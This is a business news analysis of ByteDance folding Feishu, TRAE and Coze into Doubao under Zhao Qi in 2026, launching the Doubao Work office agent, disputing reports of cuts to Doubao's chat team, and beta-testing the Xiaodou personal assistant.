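ByteDance published the revenue figure on the day it broke up Feishu, its office software business. It announced the breakup in an email to all staff at 9:30 that morning. Feishu's product team, about 4,000 people according to DoNews, joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao. Xie Xin, who had run Feishu, now reports to him. Feishu's marketing, sales and customer support staff moved to Volcano Engine and joined its new Creativity Service Platform, under Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai. The platform sells both AI models and office software. TechNode reports that Feishu's existing products stayed the same.

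The companies' products had already begun to merge, and the email mostly formalised that work. In late June ByteDance started testing a Doubao Enterprise Edition with some of Feishu's customers, and Feishu's product team did much of the development. In mid-July Doubao replaced the function in Feishu that answers employees' questions from company documents.

Feishu had done well as a place for colleagues to chat and share documents, but customers were beginning to look for agents that do the work themselves. Huxiu's *字节AI战略，变了* (2026) argues that Feishu had little of its own to offer them, because all its AI functions ran on Doubao models. Tencent was winning this market. In June the main Chinese office agents for desktop computers received more than 60 million visits, three times as many as three months earlier. Tencent's products received about half of those visits, and ByteDance's received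 14.4 million.

ByteDance had divided its effort among four teams, which made the Doubao assistant, Feishu's agent Aily, a programming tool called TRAE, and Coze, which lets people build their own agents. ByteDance had used the same method for its AI apps in 2023, but it had become wasteful once all four products could plan a task and use other software to complete it.

At the all-staff meeting on 6 August, chief executive Liang Rubo called for "high priority" and a "thick trunk", with Doubao as the trunk from which other AI products would grow. Huxiu reports that ByteDance would defend Doubao's position with consumers but shift its main AI effort to business tools. On 24 August the TRAE and Coze teams also moved to Doubao. ByteDance kept TRAE's programming tools as a separate line under the Doubao brand and merged TRAE's office functions and Coze into Doubao's own office product.

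All of these teams now report to Zhao Qi, who took over Doubao on 24 September 2025. He co-founded Chelaile, a bus-arrival app, before joining ByteDance in 2017, and later worked on Douyin's growth and on advertising. In 2022 he moved to human resources, where his team scored AI researchers around the world by their papers and results and introduced the best to Zhang Yiming.

DoNews credits him with raising Doubao's monthly users from fewer than 100 million to 382 million in a year. QuestMobile counted 157 million the month before he started, so the app's users grew about two and a half times under him, rather than fourfold. That is still remarkable growth, but it was for a free app for the public. He has less experience of selling software to companies, which involves long negotiations over data protection, access rights and liability.

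Under the new structure, the people who develop Feishu work for Zhao Qi and the people who sell it work for Tan Dai, so a customer's complaint has to pass from one organisation to another before anybody can fix the product. The advantage is that one salesperson can offer a company ByteDance's models, computing and office software together.

### Doubao Work

On 25 August, the day after the TRAE and Coze teams joined, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent for office tasks. If an employee asks for a presentation on last quarter's sales, for example, Doubao Work divides the job into steps, finds the figures in the company's Feishu documents, builds the slides and corrects them on request. With permission, it can also operate other programs on the user's computer. Long tasks can run in the cloud, so they continue after the employee switches off the laptop.

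The product came with over 200 "skills" (ready-made instructions for particular jobs) and connectors (links to other software). One connects to DingTalk, Alibaba's competitor to Feishu. Feishu users got a button for Doubao Work at the bottom of the screen, and Aily took the new brand name.

Individuals need one of the subscriptions to use Doubao Work regularly, and companies pay for the enterprise edition by the number of employees who use it. New users who downloaded or updated the desktop program got 30 days of free subscription access, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026). A month is long enough for people to hand over some routine work and become reluctant to take it back. ByteDance has not said how many of these users paid afterwards.

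Businesses should be easier to charge than the public, because a plan costing 68 yuan a month for an employee who earns 10,000 covers its cost if it saves about an hour of work. But Chinese companies are less used to paying for software than American ones. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business AI company AInnovation, told Yicai Global that companies buy AI to cut costs and work more efficiently, not to try out technology. He said it therefore has to fit their particular procedures, which requires knowledge of the industry and a good deal of custom work. ByteDance cannot provide that as cheaply as it provides a chatbot.

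The market may also be smaller than the rush into it suggests. China Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that general office agents could bring in about 39 billion yuan a year in China in three to five years, with a range of 14.5 to 92 billion. If ByteDance won a third of the market at the middle estimate, it would bring in 13 billion yuan a year, about half of what its models already brought in at July's rate.

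Liang nevertheless promised at a Feishu event on 15 September to invest more in the enterprise market. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* reports that he said companies need to integrate agents closely with AI models and collaboration software, now that agents are becoming practical to use. ByteDance owns all three, so this view suits its business. It is also plausible, because an agent without access to a company's documents can do little more than a chatbot.

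### The dispute over the chat team

A week later LatePost reported that ByteDance was cutting the team responsible for ordinary conversation in Doubao. This "general Session" team, once the largest within Doubao, had about 50 people, who planned how the chatbot should behave and tested its answers. Some would move to teams working on office work and revenue, and others would lose their jobs.

TechNode says LatePost reported that the team would shrink by about half, while 字母榜 says LatePost reported an expected cut of a third.

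Doubao's spokesman, Liu Xing, replied on Weibo on 24 September that Doubao was not laying people off and had not cut the chat team in half. He said the team had fewer than 50 members and the change affected 11 of them. Three had left the company, and the others had moved with their tasks to the shopping and office teams, where many continued the same kind of work, such as improving conversations about purchases.

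By Liu's count, the chat team lost a little under a quarter of its people, which is less than a third and far from half. Still, the accounts are closer than his denial suggests. LatePost described a plan, and ByteDance may have carried out only part of it by the time Liu replied, or changed it after the news came out. Liu did not say whether the three had wanted to leave. His numbers are the most precise available, though they come from the company's spokesman.

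He did not directly answer LatePost's other claims. According to the report, ByteDance had also broken up a separate evaluation team and reassigned some of the people who train Seed's models for conversation, because there was less demand for their work. If that is right, the change affected well over 11 people.

字母榜 considers the shift reasonable because chatbots have become hard to tell apart and every additional free conversation adds to Doubao's losses, so ByteDance gains more by improving an office task that somebody might pay for. But most of Doubao's users come for ordinary conversation, and ByteDance needs them if it wants to sell them anything else. The app might get worse if ByteDance trains the model more and more for spreadsheets, though having three fewer people will hardly affect it.

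### Xiaodou

ByteDance is still developing new consumer products. On 24 November 2026 it began a test of Xiaodou ("little bean"), a personal assistant that can act without being asked, for instance by reminding its user of an unfinished job. It can also phone businesses on the user's behalf.

People need an invitation code to use Xiaodou, and the code comes with free credits, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). The credits suggest that ByteDance may later charge by use. That would suit an assistant that keeps working in the background and so needs far more computing than a chatbot. The company has not announced a price.

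Keeping the test separate also limits the damage from mistakes. An assistant that phones the wrong restaurant or cancels the wrong appointment can cause trouble for people who never agreed to deal with it. ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's functions into the main Doubao app gradually, but has not said when or which of them will be free.
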